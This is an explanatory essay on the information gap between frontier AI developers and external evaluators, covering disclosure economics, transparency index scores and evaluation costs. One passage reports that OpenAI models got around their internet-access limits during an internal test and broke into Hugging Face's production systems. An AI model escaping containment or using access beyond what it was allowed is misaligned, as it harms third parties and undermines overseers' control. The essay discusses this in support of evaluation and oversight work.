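# Whether disclosure can resolve the information gap between AI developers and external evaluators

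## What developers know that outside evaluators do not

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, choose the safeguards, and publish some account of the results. Governments, customers and the public then have to decide how far to rely on that account. Outside people and organizations, called external evaluators, help them by independently examining the models and the developers' practices. These evaluators start out knowing less than the developer, which built the model, saw it fail and kept the records. Disclosure, in which the developer shares such information with others, can narrow this gap, but it is harder to say by how much.

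Economists call this kind of gap information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows something relevant that the other does not. It is common. Borrowers know more than lenders about whether they will repay, and managers know more than shareholders about profits, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) pointed out when it awarded its economics prize to three theorists of the subject.

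### The market for lemons

One of the three, Akerlof (1970), had used second-hand cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* to show how much damage an asymmetry can do. An owner who has driven a car long enough knows whether it is sound or a "lemon", the American term for a bad car. A buyer cannot tell, so sound cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of sound cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, buyers will pay less, and the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

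In Akerlof's numerical version, the market vanishes. Quality, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, and the average car is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. Because this is less than p whatever the price, nobody buys.

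*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pressure on AI companies. A careful developer spends money on safety work, but customers don't reward it if they can't tell its claims from the similar claims of a careless developer that spent less. Sellers of good cars want to prove their cars are good, and economists have an argument, called unraveling, that this can lead sellers to disclose the truth without any law. In one respect the car market is a milder case than AI, because a wary buyer can refuse a doubtful car, while many of the people a dangerous model could hurt had no part in the sale.

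### Hidden facts and hidden conduct

The car buyer lacks a fact about the car. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called this kind of problem hidden information and distinguished it from hidden action, where one party cannot observe what the other does. A life insurer faces hidden information when it doesn't know which customers are likely to die young. Examples of hidden action include a patient who can't check whether a physician is being diligent and a society that can't fully monitor a polluter.

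Frontier AI involves both hidden facts, such as what a model can do, and hidden conduct, such as how the company tests the model, monitors it and uses it in its own work.

Evaluators need different evidence to judge a model's capabilities than to judge a developer's conduct. With a good enough test and enough access, an outsider can measure, without relying on the developer's word, whether a model can break into a computer network. Conduct is harder to verify. Arrow observed that if an outcome depended only on one party's action, the other party could infer the action from the outcome. But luck usually plays a part too. A developer that barely monitors its AI agents may go a year without an incident, and its record will then look the same as a careful developer's.

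According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), third-party evaluators have typically tested versions of a model through an API, an interface that accepts queries and returns answers. These evaluators see little of the company's internal systems. The paper cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models got around the limits on internet access during an internal test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Querying the models beforehand might have shown that they had the skill to do this, but it could hardly have shown whether OpenAI's containment would hold. This limitation has led to interest in embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access like an employee's.

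### What frontier developers hold

Training data is the most familiar example. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says companies usually limit what they share about it. They can have good reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but the report adds that withholding the information can also hide the use of unlicensed material. Researchers have shown that removing certain material before training can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, and an evaluator who can't see the data has trouble telling whether a developer removed it.

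*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they make public. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. The fall probably overstates the change, because the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies. But some companies did disclose less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Overall, companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and how that use affects the economy.

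Companies publish many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that these often came with too little detail to be reproduced. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, a high score could reflect either ability or memorized answers.

Developers leave some of their evidence unpublished. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which argued from evidence about how dangerous its models are, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the argument for this conclusion relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which the public version only summarized. Anthropic had shown additional material to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier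 models. In its original review, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Developers also know about models that outsiders have never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's staff were already using unreleased models in their research, so an evaluator limited to public products would have been testing older systems than those the staff were using.

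Developers also hold the records of their own incidents and the details of their safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but even there, Charnock and colleagues report, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Secrecy about safeguards is sometimes justified. Brundage and colleagues mention that developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model toward chemical or biological weapons, since publishing them could help a malicious reader. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a much weaker one to keep them from a vetted evaluator.

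*Information Flow* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), points out that developers, too, may lack information about how customers deploy their systems, and may make inaccurate claims as a result.

### From developer to evaluator, and from evaluator to everyone else

There are two information gaps to close, one between the developer and the evaluator, and another between the evaluator and the public or regulator who relies on the evaluation. Closing one does not necessarily close the other, because an evaluator who has seen the evidence still has to report what it shows.

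Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a study that METR published on November 5, 2026. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, where it interviewed staff and had data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

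Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of giving other companies a roadmap for going faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that it accepts model access and usage credits from the companies. METR learned a great deal, and its conclusions are worth having, but a reader who doubts them has little to check them against.

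METR made the same split part of its procedure in an earlier exercise. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could reveal, and METR then wrote the public version, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

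A university team could test a public chatbot and post every prompt and answer. Its readers would then know everything the team knows, but neither the team nor its readers would know anything about the models the developer has kept in-house.

### What the developer does not know either

Some questions about AI models are ones that even developers cannot answer. Researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model gives a particular output, and tests before release often fail to predict behavior afterwards. Bengio and colleagues therefore list these gaps in scientific understanding separately from information asymmetries, and argue that policymakers would still face the asymmetries if science filled the gaps. Nor would the gaps close if a developer disclosed everything it knows.

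In Akerlof's model, if owners and buyers are equally unsure about each car, trade goes ahead much as it would with full knowledge, at a price that reflects expected quality. The trouble comes when one side knows more than the other. In AI safety, shared uncertainty is also a problem, because a developer and an evaluator who are equally unsure about a model may agree to release it and both be wrong, and much of the harm falls on other people.

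METR's November study involves both an information asymmetry and uncertainty about what the data mean. The public lacks some of the evidence, but Infobae reports that researchers at METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret the data. In informal polls, for instance, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual speedups do not add up to an equal speedup for the company. Publishing every response would let the public see the estimates but would not settle how to interpret them.

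Roughly, disclosure can help with questions that somebody at the developer could answer today, while questions that nobody there could answer need research. Unread records fall in between, because the company has the answer but does not know it. The Hugging Face investigation produced so much material that the investigators gave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

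### Channels of disclosure and kinds of evaluator

Developers disclose information by publishing documents, such as risk reports and the system cards that accompany new models, by reporting to regulators in confidence, and by giving evaluators access to models, staff or records. Laws have begun to require some of this. Illinois' SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's requirements.

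NTIA describes information as flowing by "push" and "pull". When a company pushes out documents, it decides which questions to answer. An evaluator with access can pull information by asking about things the company never thought of or would have preferred not to raise. Confidential reports are mostly push, unless the regulator can demand more.

External evaluators include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have tested models before release and, as Brundage and colleagues recount, found safety problems that developers then fixed. They also include nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risk, and academics, who often have access only to the public product. An audit is more formal than what most of these evaluators do. The auditor checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard,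 using evidence the auditor can examine.

Evaluators also differ in what they may publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs the company's permission to publish, while METR, in the highest, does not. Anthropic can still ask METR to remove certain narrow categories of information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how external assessments should work or what should happen to their results.

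### When disclosure has done enough

No evaluator will learn everything a developer knows, and most decisions don't require it. It is more useful to judge the gap one decision at a time. Disclosure has resolved the gap for a given decision if seeing everything relevant that the developer knows would not change the choice the evaluator makes on the evidence they already have.

Whether undisclosed data affects a regulator's decision can depend on the threshold for action. The public system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR calculated 1.9 because, Infobae reports, it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. If a regulator had to order a special review whenever the central estimate passed 1.5, the system card would be enough, since both figures exceed that threshold. With a threshold of 1.8, the regulator would order the review only if it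 had METR's figure.

Evaluators can't apply the standard with certainty, because it depends on evidence they haven't seen. They can estimate how likely that evidence is to change their answer, and press for access where the chance is high. A decision can also meet the standard and still be wrong. If the developer has overlooked a dangerous ability in its own model, an evaluator who has read every file may overlook it too, even though there is no information gap between them.

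## Whether developers will disclose without being made to

Evaluators would have to press much less for access if developers volunteered what they know, including bad results. According to the unraveling argument, developers will do this. The conclusion follows from the argument's assumptions, but frontier AI fits those assumptions poorly, and a little algebra shows how much nondisclosure to expect when the assumptions fail.

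### The unraveling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) are both about a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. The seller may keep quiet but can't lie without being caught, because buyers can check any claim.

Suppose developers' models have safety scores from 0 to 100, with every score equally common. Each developer knows its own score and wants outsiders to believe it is high. If no developer publishes its score, outsiders can only assume the average, 50. They would underrate a developer with a score of 80 by 30 points, so it publishes, and so does every other developer above 50. Outsiders now know that the silent developers all score below 50, and they assume 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then publish too, the assumed score drops to 12.5, and the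 process repeats.

Suppose the silent developers are those that score below some t. Their average score is t/2, so outsiders credit each of them with t/2. A developer just under t would get nearly twice that credit by publishing, so it would do better to publish. This holds for any t above zero, so only a developer that scores 0 has nothing to gain by publishing, and outsiders can infer its score from its silence.

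Being vague doesn't help developers either. If a developer says only that its score is above 60, a sceptical reader assumes it is 60, so a developer that scored 75 would rather say 75.

The argument that developers will disclose voluntarily works only if disclosure is free, readers can verify it, everyone knows that the developer has the information, and readers treat silence as bad news. The verification condition alone limits the argument mostly to what models can do, because a developer's conduct is harder to verify.

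The argument also depends on all readers agreeing on what counts as good news, and with AI they may not. A model's skill at breaking into computer networks could attract a security firm but alarm a regulator. A developer that sells to the firm and answers to the regulator would want to give them different impressions of that skill.

### When disclosure has a cost

*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. Verrecchia considered information that rivals could use. An AI developer might also worry about lawsuits. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. The risk of such a settlement gives any developer a reason to say little about its training data, however safe its model is.

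The cost of publishing, c, is measured in the same points as safety. A developer with score q ends up with q − c if it publishes and with the silent group's average, t/2, if it stays silent. A developer at the threshold t is indifferent between the two, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

With a cost of 10, then, every developer scoring below 20 stays silent. A developer with a score of 15 would keep 5 after publishing but gets 10 by staying silent. One with a score of 30 would keep 20 after publishing, so it publishes. The threshold is twice the cost because the silent group now includes developers with scores above zero, who raise its average and make silence worth more than zero. If the cost reaches 50, no developer publishes.

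At a disclosure cost of 10, four-fifths of developers disclose. This helps an evaluator concerned with catastrophe less than the proportion suggests, because the fifth who stay silent are the worst. Outsiders know that these developers score below 20 but can't tell a 2 from a 19.

The formula also assumes that disclosure costs every developer the same amount. If some would lose far more than others to rivals or in court, a safe developer may stay silent to avoid those losses, and outsiders learn even less from its silence.

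### When nobody knows who has tested

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) assumed that disclosure costs a company nothing, but that outsiders can't tell whether it has any information to disclose. A company with bad news can then stay silent, and outsiders can't be sure it is withholding anything.

Suppose half of 100 developers have tested their models, and testing is unrelated to how safe a model is. The 50 untested developers then have an average safety score of 50. They have no results to publish and can't prove that they have none, so a tested developer that scores below some threshold t can stay silent and pass for untested.

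The 50 tested developers are evenly distributed between 0 and 100, so t/2 of them fall below t, with an average score of t/2. The average score of everyone who is silent is then

(50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) / (50 + t/2).

At the threshold, a tested developer gets the same credit for staying silent as for publishing, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, whose positive solution is t = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41.

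So only about 29 of the 50 tested developers publish their scores. The other 21 or so stay silent, and outsiders cannot distinguish them from the 50 untested developers. Outsiders therefore treat a silent developer that scored 5 as if it had scored 41, even though it has not lied, and it faces no penalty.

As more developers test, the range of results they can hide shrinks, but slowly. If 90 of the 100 developers have tested, those with results below 24 still hide them. Even if 99 have, those with results below 9 can hide them by passing for the one that hasn't tested. It would help more if outsiders could see who had tested. A developer known to have results could no longer pass for one without them, and the original argument would apply to it again.

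In 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing information about its safety tests. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that in the meantime it was unclear to outsiders whether Google had done any safety testing. Google did eventually publish, so it may only have been slow to report its tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

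### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Even when disclosure is free and developers are informed, voluntary disclosure depends on people treating silence as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of whether they do.

In their game, one player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could show the number to a second player, the receiver, or withhold it, but could not misstate it. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more the closer the guess was. The sender earned more the higher the receiver guessed.

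If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom supposed, senders with a number above 1 would show it, and a receiver who saw no number would guess 1. If receivers instead drew no inference from silence, they would guess the overall average, 3. Senders with a 1 or a 2 would then gain by hiding it, and the average hidden number would be 1.5, half of what receivers guessed.

Real players did not reach full disclosure. Senders disclosed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers assumed the withheld numbers were better than they were. When Jin and colleagues asked senders what they expected receivers to do, the senders' answers were accurate on average. Senders also adjusted how much they withheld based on those expectations, which suggests that much of the withholding was a sensible response to overly trusting receivers.

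The receivers who made trusting guesses lacked repeated feedback on how their guesses turned out. This is discouraging for AI, because feedback about rare disasters is scarce. A developer could withhold an alarming result and then go years without visible harm, and its readers would learn not to worry about silence.

A minority of trusting readers can be enough to keep some developers silent. On the same scale of 0 to 100, with free disclosure and every developer tested, let t be the score below which developers stay silent. If a quarter of readers credit any silent developer with 50 and the rest correctly assume t/2, the average credit for silence is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × t/2, which equals t when t is 20. Developers scoring below 20 therefore stay silent, the same result as with a disclosure cost of 10.

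A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose information. For AI, this could be as simple as a public table with a blank beside the name of each developer that hasn't answered.

### How buyers respond to what sellers disclose

A developer also needs some reward for disclosing, and that reward depends on how readers act on good news. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Life Gives You AI*, using a simulated market for AI systems with 330 people as buyers.

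Each person made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, and each correct answer earned 30 coins. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The researchers replaced the pool after every decision so that nobody could find a good system and keep using it.

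Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others got partial disclosure, an accuracy label that was imperfect because a third of the lemons also had the high rating. The rest got full disclosure, which added the quality of each system's training data and let them identify the good systems with certainty. The researchers tested full disclosure only in the market with nine lemons, with 30 people, compared with 50 in each of the other conditions.

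Partial disclosure raised average earnings by about 36 coins per task when there were three lemons and by 24 when there were six. People chose better systems but didn't hand over more decisions. With nine lemons, the gain was only 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. The label was nearly useless there because three of the four highly rated systems were lemons.

Full disclosure in the same market raised earnings by 91 coins per task. Yet participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could see which system would be right nine times in ten. Erlei and colleagues put the average loss at 147 coins, around a fifth of what participants would have earned by always delegating. The researchers suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain why participants didn't delegate more.

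The experiment can't show whether sellers would volunteer information, because the researchers fixed the prices and decided what each buyer saw. But it does suggest that proving quality brings a smaller reward than the theory assumes, so fewer developers would disclose. If each point of proven safety brings a developer only half a point of benefit, a disclosure cost of 10 stops developers with safety scores below 40 from disclosing, rather than only those below 20.

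It also casts some doubt on whether feedback makes readers less trusting. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, but in the markets with six or nine lemons, those who saw only names kept underestimating the number of lemons, and their estimates barely improved.

### What vendors tell public buyers

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that US state and local governments ask AI vendors to answer about their own products. The researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

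Sixteen of the 39 vendor forms got the top score for explaining the product's intended use and its limits, but 22 got the lowest score for describing its training data. One vendor said only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without a figure. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't compare one product with another.

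The interviews help explain this. The GovAI Coalition, the group of governments behind the form, keeps a searchable public registry of completed forms, and some vendors used it to advertise. They also feared that competitors could get their answers through public-records laws. One called its methods "our edge". Verrecchia described this kind of cost, and it is especially high when a vendor can't inform the buyer without also informing the public.

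Many of the vendors couldn't answer the question because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it had been trained on. As in Dye's disclosure model, this protects vendors who could answer but would rather not, since an official who sees a blank answer can't tell whether the vendor doesn't know or is unwilling to say.

The readers also weren't as demanding as the theory requires. One official told Kuehnert and colleagues that the agency didn't care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem. Others wanted details, especially about training data, but both sides acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret them.

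The vendors in the interviews were mostly small firms, and frontier developers may behave differently because they have more lawyers and more to hide from rivals. Still, filling in the form had become a condition of joining the coalition, and many vendors answered with generalities. A disclosure rule that only requires developers to answer open questions is easy to meet without telling the reader much.

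### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has publicly scored frontier developers on how much they disclose. Each score is the number of indicators, out of 100, that a company satisfies, such as disclosing the size of its training data. The index has had three editions, and the third was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it in October 2026.

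| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | All the companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers collected information on six |

Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise in 2024 to a change of method, so it is weaker evidence of unraveling than it first appears. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to write reports, in which the companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. Some of it was innocuous. Several companies, for example, explained that they used no human labor to create training data. A reader who had taken their earlier silence as bad news would have been wrong. Apparently nobody had asked them, or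 they had seen no benefit in saying so.

The drop in the 2025 average is just as hard to interpret. The 2024 average covers only companies that had agreed to write a report, while the 2025 average includes six that did not provide one. Some of the rewritten indicators were also stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Comparing companies within one edition avoids some of these problems, since they all faced the same questions. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Scores also fell by different amounts. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, while Amazon lost 2 points and Anthropic 5. Tougher questions may have lowered some companies' scores more than others,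 but they are unlikely to account for differences this large.

IBM scored 95 in 2025 and satisfied six indicators that no other company did, but its openness doesn't seem to have led the largest developers to follow. If disclosure were unraveling, the most open company would put pressure on the next, and so on down the list. Instead, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. A public ranking may thus do some of what the VoxEU column recommended, by drawing attention to companies that don't disclose, but it may have little effect on a company that is already clear of the lowest ranks.

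The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. One plausible reason for their high scores is that business customers, unlike the wider public, ask questions before signing a contract and can buy elsewhere if they dislike the answers.

The index is only a rough test of the theory. As Exame notes, it measures what companies publish, not how good their models are, so it can't show whether the companies that publish little are withholding bad news. Many of its indicators, such as water use, have little to do with dangerous capabilities, and three editions with changing questions are weak evidence of a trend. Still, the results count against the stronger claim that competition will push developers steadily toward openness, because over two years the leading developers moved in different directions and none came close to full disclosure.

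### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

If developers don't disclose enough voluntarily, governments can compel them to, and some laws now require safety reports. But a duty to disclose test results applies only to tests a developer has run, so a developer that expects bad results can choose not to test.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) analyzes a seller who doesn't know the quality of its product until it runs a test. It finds that compulsory disclosure could leave buyers with less information than voluntary disclosure would, by removing the seller's reason to test.

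In the earlier example, where half of developers have been tested and disclosure is voluntary, a silent developer gets credit for a score of about 41.4. An untested developer that runs the test can keep that credit by hiding any lower result. It would publish any higher result, and those average about 70.7. Across all possible results, its credit averages about 58.6, so testing gains it about 17.2 points before subtracting the cost of the test.

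If disclosure is instead compulsory for any developer that has tested, nobody can hide a bad result, so outsiders correctly conclude that silent developers have not tested and credit them with the average score, 50. A developer that tests must publish whatever it finds, and its score will also be 50 on average. The expected gain from testing therefore falls to zero, and if the test costs anything, a developer that cares only about its reputation won't run it. Testing was attractive under the voluntary rule partly because the developer could hide a bad result.

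Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that mandatory disclosure is better for consumers given what companies already know, but that voluntary disclosure leads companies to learn more about their products' risks, which in some cases makes it the better rule overall. They also found that the difference disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. Such a company gains nothing by concealing a risk because it bears the cost either way. Strict liability would be less effective for frontier AI if the worst harms cost more than any company could pay.

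Real developers have other reasons to test. They want to find faults before customers do, and a high score on a programming test helps sell the product. They are most likely to skip tests that have little commercial use and could bring unwelcome obligations, such as measuring whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. Such studies are also expensive. An outsider would find it hard to establish how often developers skip tests, because a skipped test leaves no results to find.

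The natural response is to require testing as well. A developer then can't gain by staying ignorant, and if it must also publish, outsiders see every score. A duty to test would have some effect even without compulsory publication, because a developer known to have results can't pass for one that has none. But the lowest scorers would still keep quiet, because publishing has costs and some readers don't take silence as a bad sign. Evaluators need those developers' results most, so there is a good case for requiring both testing and publication.

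A testing duty is harder to write than a disclosure duty. A law that specifies particular tests will miss dangers nobody had thought of when it passed, but one that requires only "appropriate" testing lets developers decide how thoroughly to test. A developer that would rather not find a danger can then run a weak test or choose one likely to give a favorable result. Regulators could instead have outside evaluators choose and run the tests, but the evaluators would still need the money, skill and access to do the work.

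## What it costs an evaluator to obtain and understand the information

An evaluator may still learn little when a developer discloses everything it has, because someone has to run the tests, read the records and work out what they mean. The money, time and skill this takes are the acquisition cost. If that cost exceeds what the information is worth to the person who would have to bear it, the information goes unused, even when the developer offers it freely.

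The evidence can be too long for an evaluator to read. When a model works as an agent, it carries out a task over many steps, and the log of those steps, called a transcript, is often the best evidence of how it got its result. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluation runs can take 100 million to 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading 100 million tokens would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Many of those tokens are probably the model rereading its own earlier steps, but even if nine-tenths of them are, the rest would take about three months of work to read.

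### What it costs to run the tests

Someone has to pay for the computing that produces a transcript before anyone can read it. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass through one software-engineering benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, costs from a few hundred dollars to over $2,200. A comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The researchers who ran it decided against running one model on a web-browsing benchmark because they expected that run alone to cost about $20,000 (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025).

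A single run is also weak evidence, because an agent's results vary from run to run. On one customer-service benchmark, success can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight of eight runs. Running the $40,000 comparison eight times would cost about $320,000.

On older benchmarks made up of short questions, researchers could cut the computation by a factor of 100 or more and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the largest reductions so far are by factors of 2 to 3.5. Rankings are also less useful to an evaluator worried about dangerous capabilities, who needs to know whether a model can do a particular thing, regardless of how other models perform.

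Spending less on testing can also make a dangerous model look safe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this by giving models different token limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with limits of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated how long a task one recent model could complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The estimate rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

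AISI also found that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. At the list prices of Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, a billion tokens would cost between $15,000 and $75,000, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. At those prices, running fifty week-long tasks eight times each, with a billion tokens per run, would cost $6 million to $30 million.

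*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, puts the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a year. It also argues for spending the money early, because a capability that only an expensive run can bring out today will soon be cheap to use, and many more people will then have it.

### What a test is worth

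Whether a test is worth paying for depends on the decision it informs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Passing a dangerous model causes society a loss of 100 units, and holding back a safe one causes a loss of 20. Without a test, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 from passing the model and 0.9 × 20 = 18 from holding it back, so the evaluator passes it.

Suppose a test detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it (the test's sensitivity) and clears 90% of the models that don't (its specificity). The evaluator holds back any model the test flags and passes the rest. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 from missed dangerous models and 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8 from safe models held back. The total falls from 10 to 3.8, so the test is worth 6.2.

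If the sensitivity is s and nothing else changes, the test is worth 10s − 1.8. A cheaper version that catches the capability only 40% of the time, because it cuts the model off too early, is worth 2.2. Below a sensitivity of 18%, the evaluator would do better to ignore the test.

The 6.2 is the test's value to society as a whole. An evaluator that bears only a tenth of the losses, as an insurer might, gains 0.62. It would turn down the test at a cost of 1, even though the test is worth more than six times that to society.

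### Why nobody may want to pay

The insurer might also wait for someone else to pay, then read the published result for free. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) analyzes the consequences of this kind of waiting in a financial market.

Traders in their model can hold a safe asset or a risky one. The risky asset's return is θ + ε. Any trader can pay a cost c to learn θ in advance, but nobody can learn ε. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high, which raises the price, so the others can learn something about θ from the price.

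If θ alone moved the price, the market would have no stable outcome. Anyone watching the price could work out θ exactly. Traders who had paid to learn θ could do just as well without paying, so nobody would pay. But then the price would carry no information about θ, and a trader would gain by paying to learn it.

What rescues it is noise. If the supply of the asset also varies at random, a high price may mean a high θ or merely a short supply, so traders who pay keep some of their advantage. More of them pay until the advantage is worth exactly what it costs. As long as some traders are paying and others aren't, this gives

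Var(return | price) / Var(return | θ) = e^(2ac),

where the top line is the variance in the return, a measure of uncertainty, facing a trader who sees only the price, the bottom line is the variance facing one who has paid, and a is how strongly traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.1, the ratio is about 1.22, so traders who rely on the price face 22% more variance. More noise leaves the ratio unchanged, because it draws in just enough extra paying traders to offset it. A higher cost of information widens it.

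Evaluation resembles this market in that tests are expensive and published results are free to everyone. Evaluators are worse off in one way, because a trader can profit from information before the rest of the market works it out, while an evaluator who publishes gives the finding away at once. This is close to the case without noise, in which nobody pays for information.

The analogy fails in other respects. Traders who know more gain partly at the expense of those who know less, and Grossman and Stiglitz left open whether society benefits from the information. The main benefit of a good evaluation is that fewer people get hurt. Their result also assumes many small traders, none of whom expects to affect the price. But a national government may pay for testing even though others can read the result for free, because it bears much of the loss from a disaster at home and can see that if it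 doesn't test, perhaps nobody will. Finally, any trader can buy θ at the going cost, but an evaluator can't buy what a developer refuses to provide, however much money it has.

### Public and pooled funding

Suppose the test in the earlier example costs 3 and ten parties each bear a tenth of the losses. None will buy it alone, because each would spend 3 to gain 0.62. If each contributes 0.3, each comes out 0.32 ahead. But a party that lets the other nine pay gains the full 0.62, so a voluntary pool can easily fail. Taxes or a levy on developers solve this by making payment compulsory. Donors who care about other people's losses can also cover the cost, and at present they provide much of the funding.

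METR runs on donations, with a small contract from the European AI Office. AI companies also give it free usage, without which a week-long task that consumes billions of tokens would be hard to afford. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists. Contributions for the whole of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC (2026). The August 14, 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Donors may pay out commitments over several years, so these last two figures aren't quite comparable, but the growth is large.

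Other nonprofits have less money. Epoch AI, for example, studies trends in AI. Its *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026 and a $22.7 million grant in October 2026. The computing grant is slightly less than the cost of two of the $320,000 comparisons.

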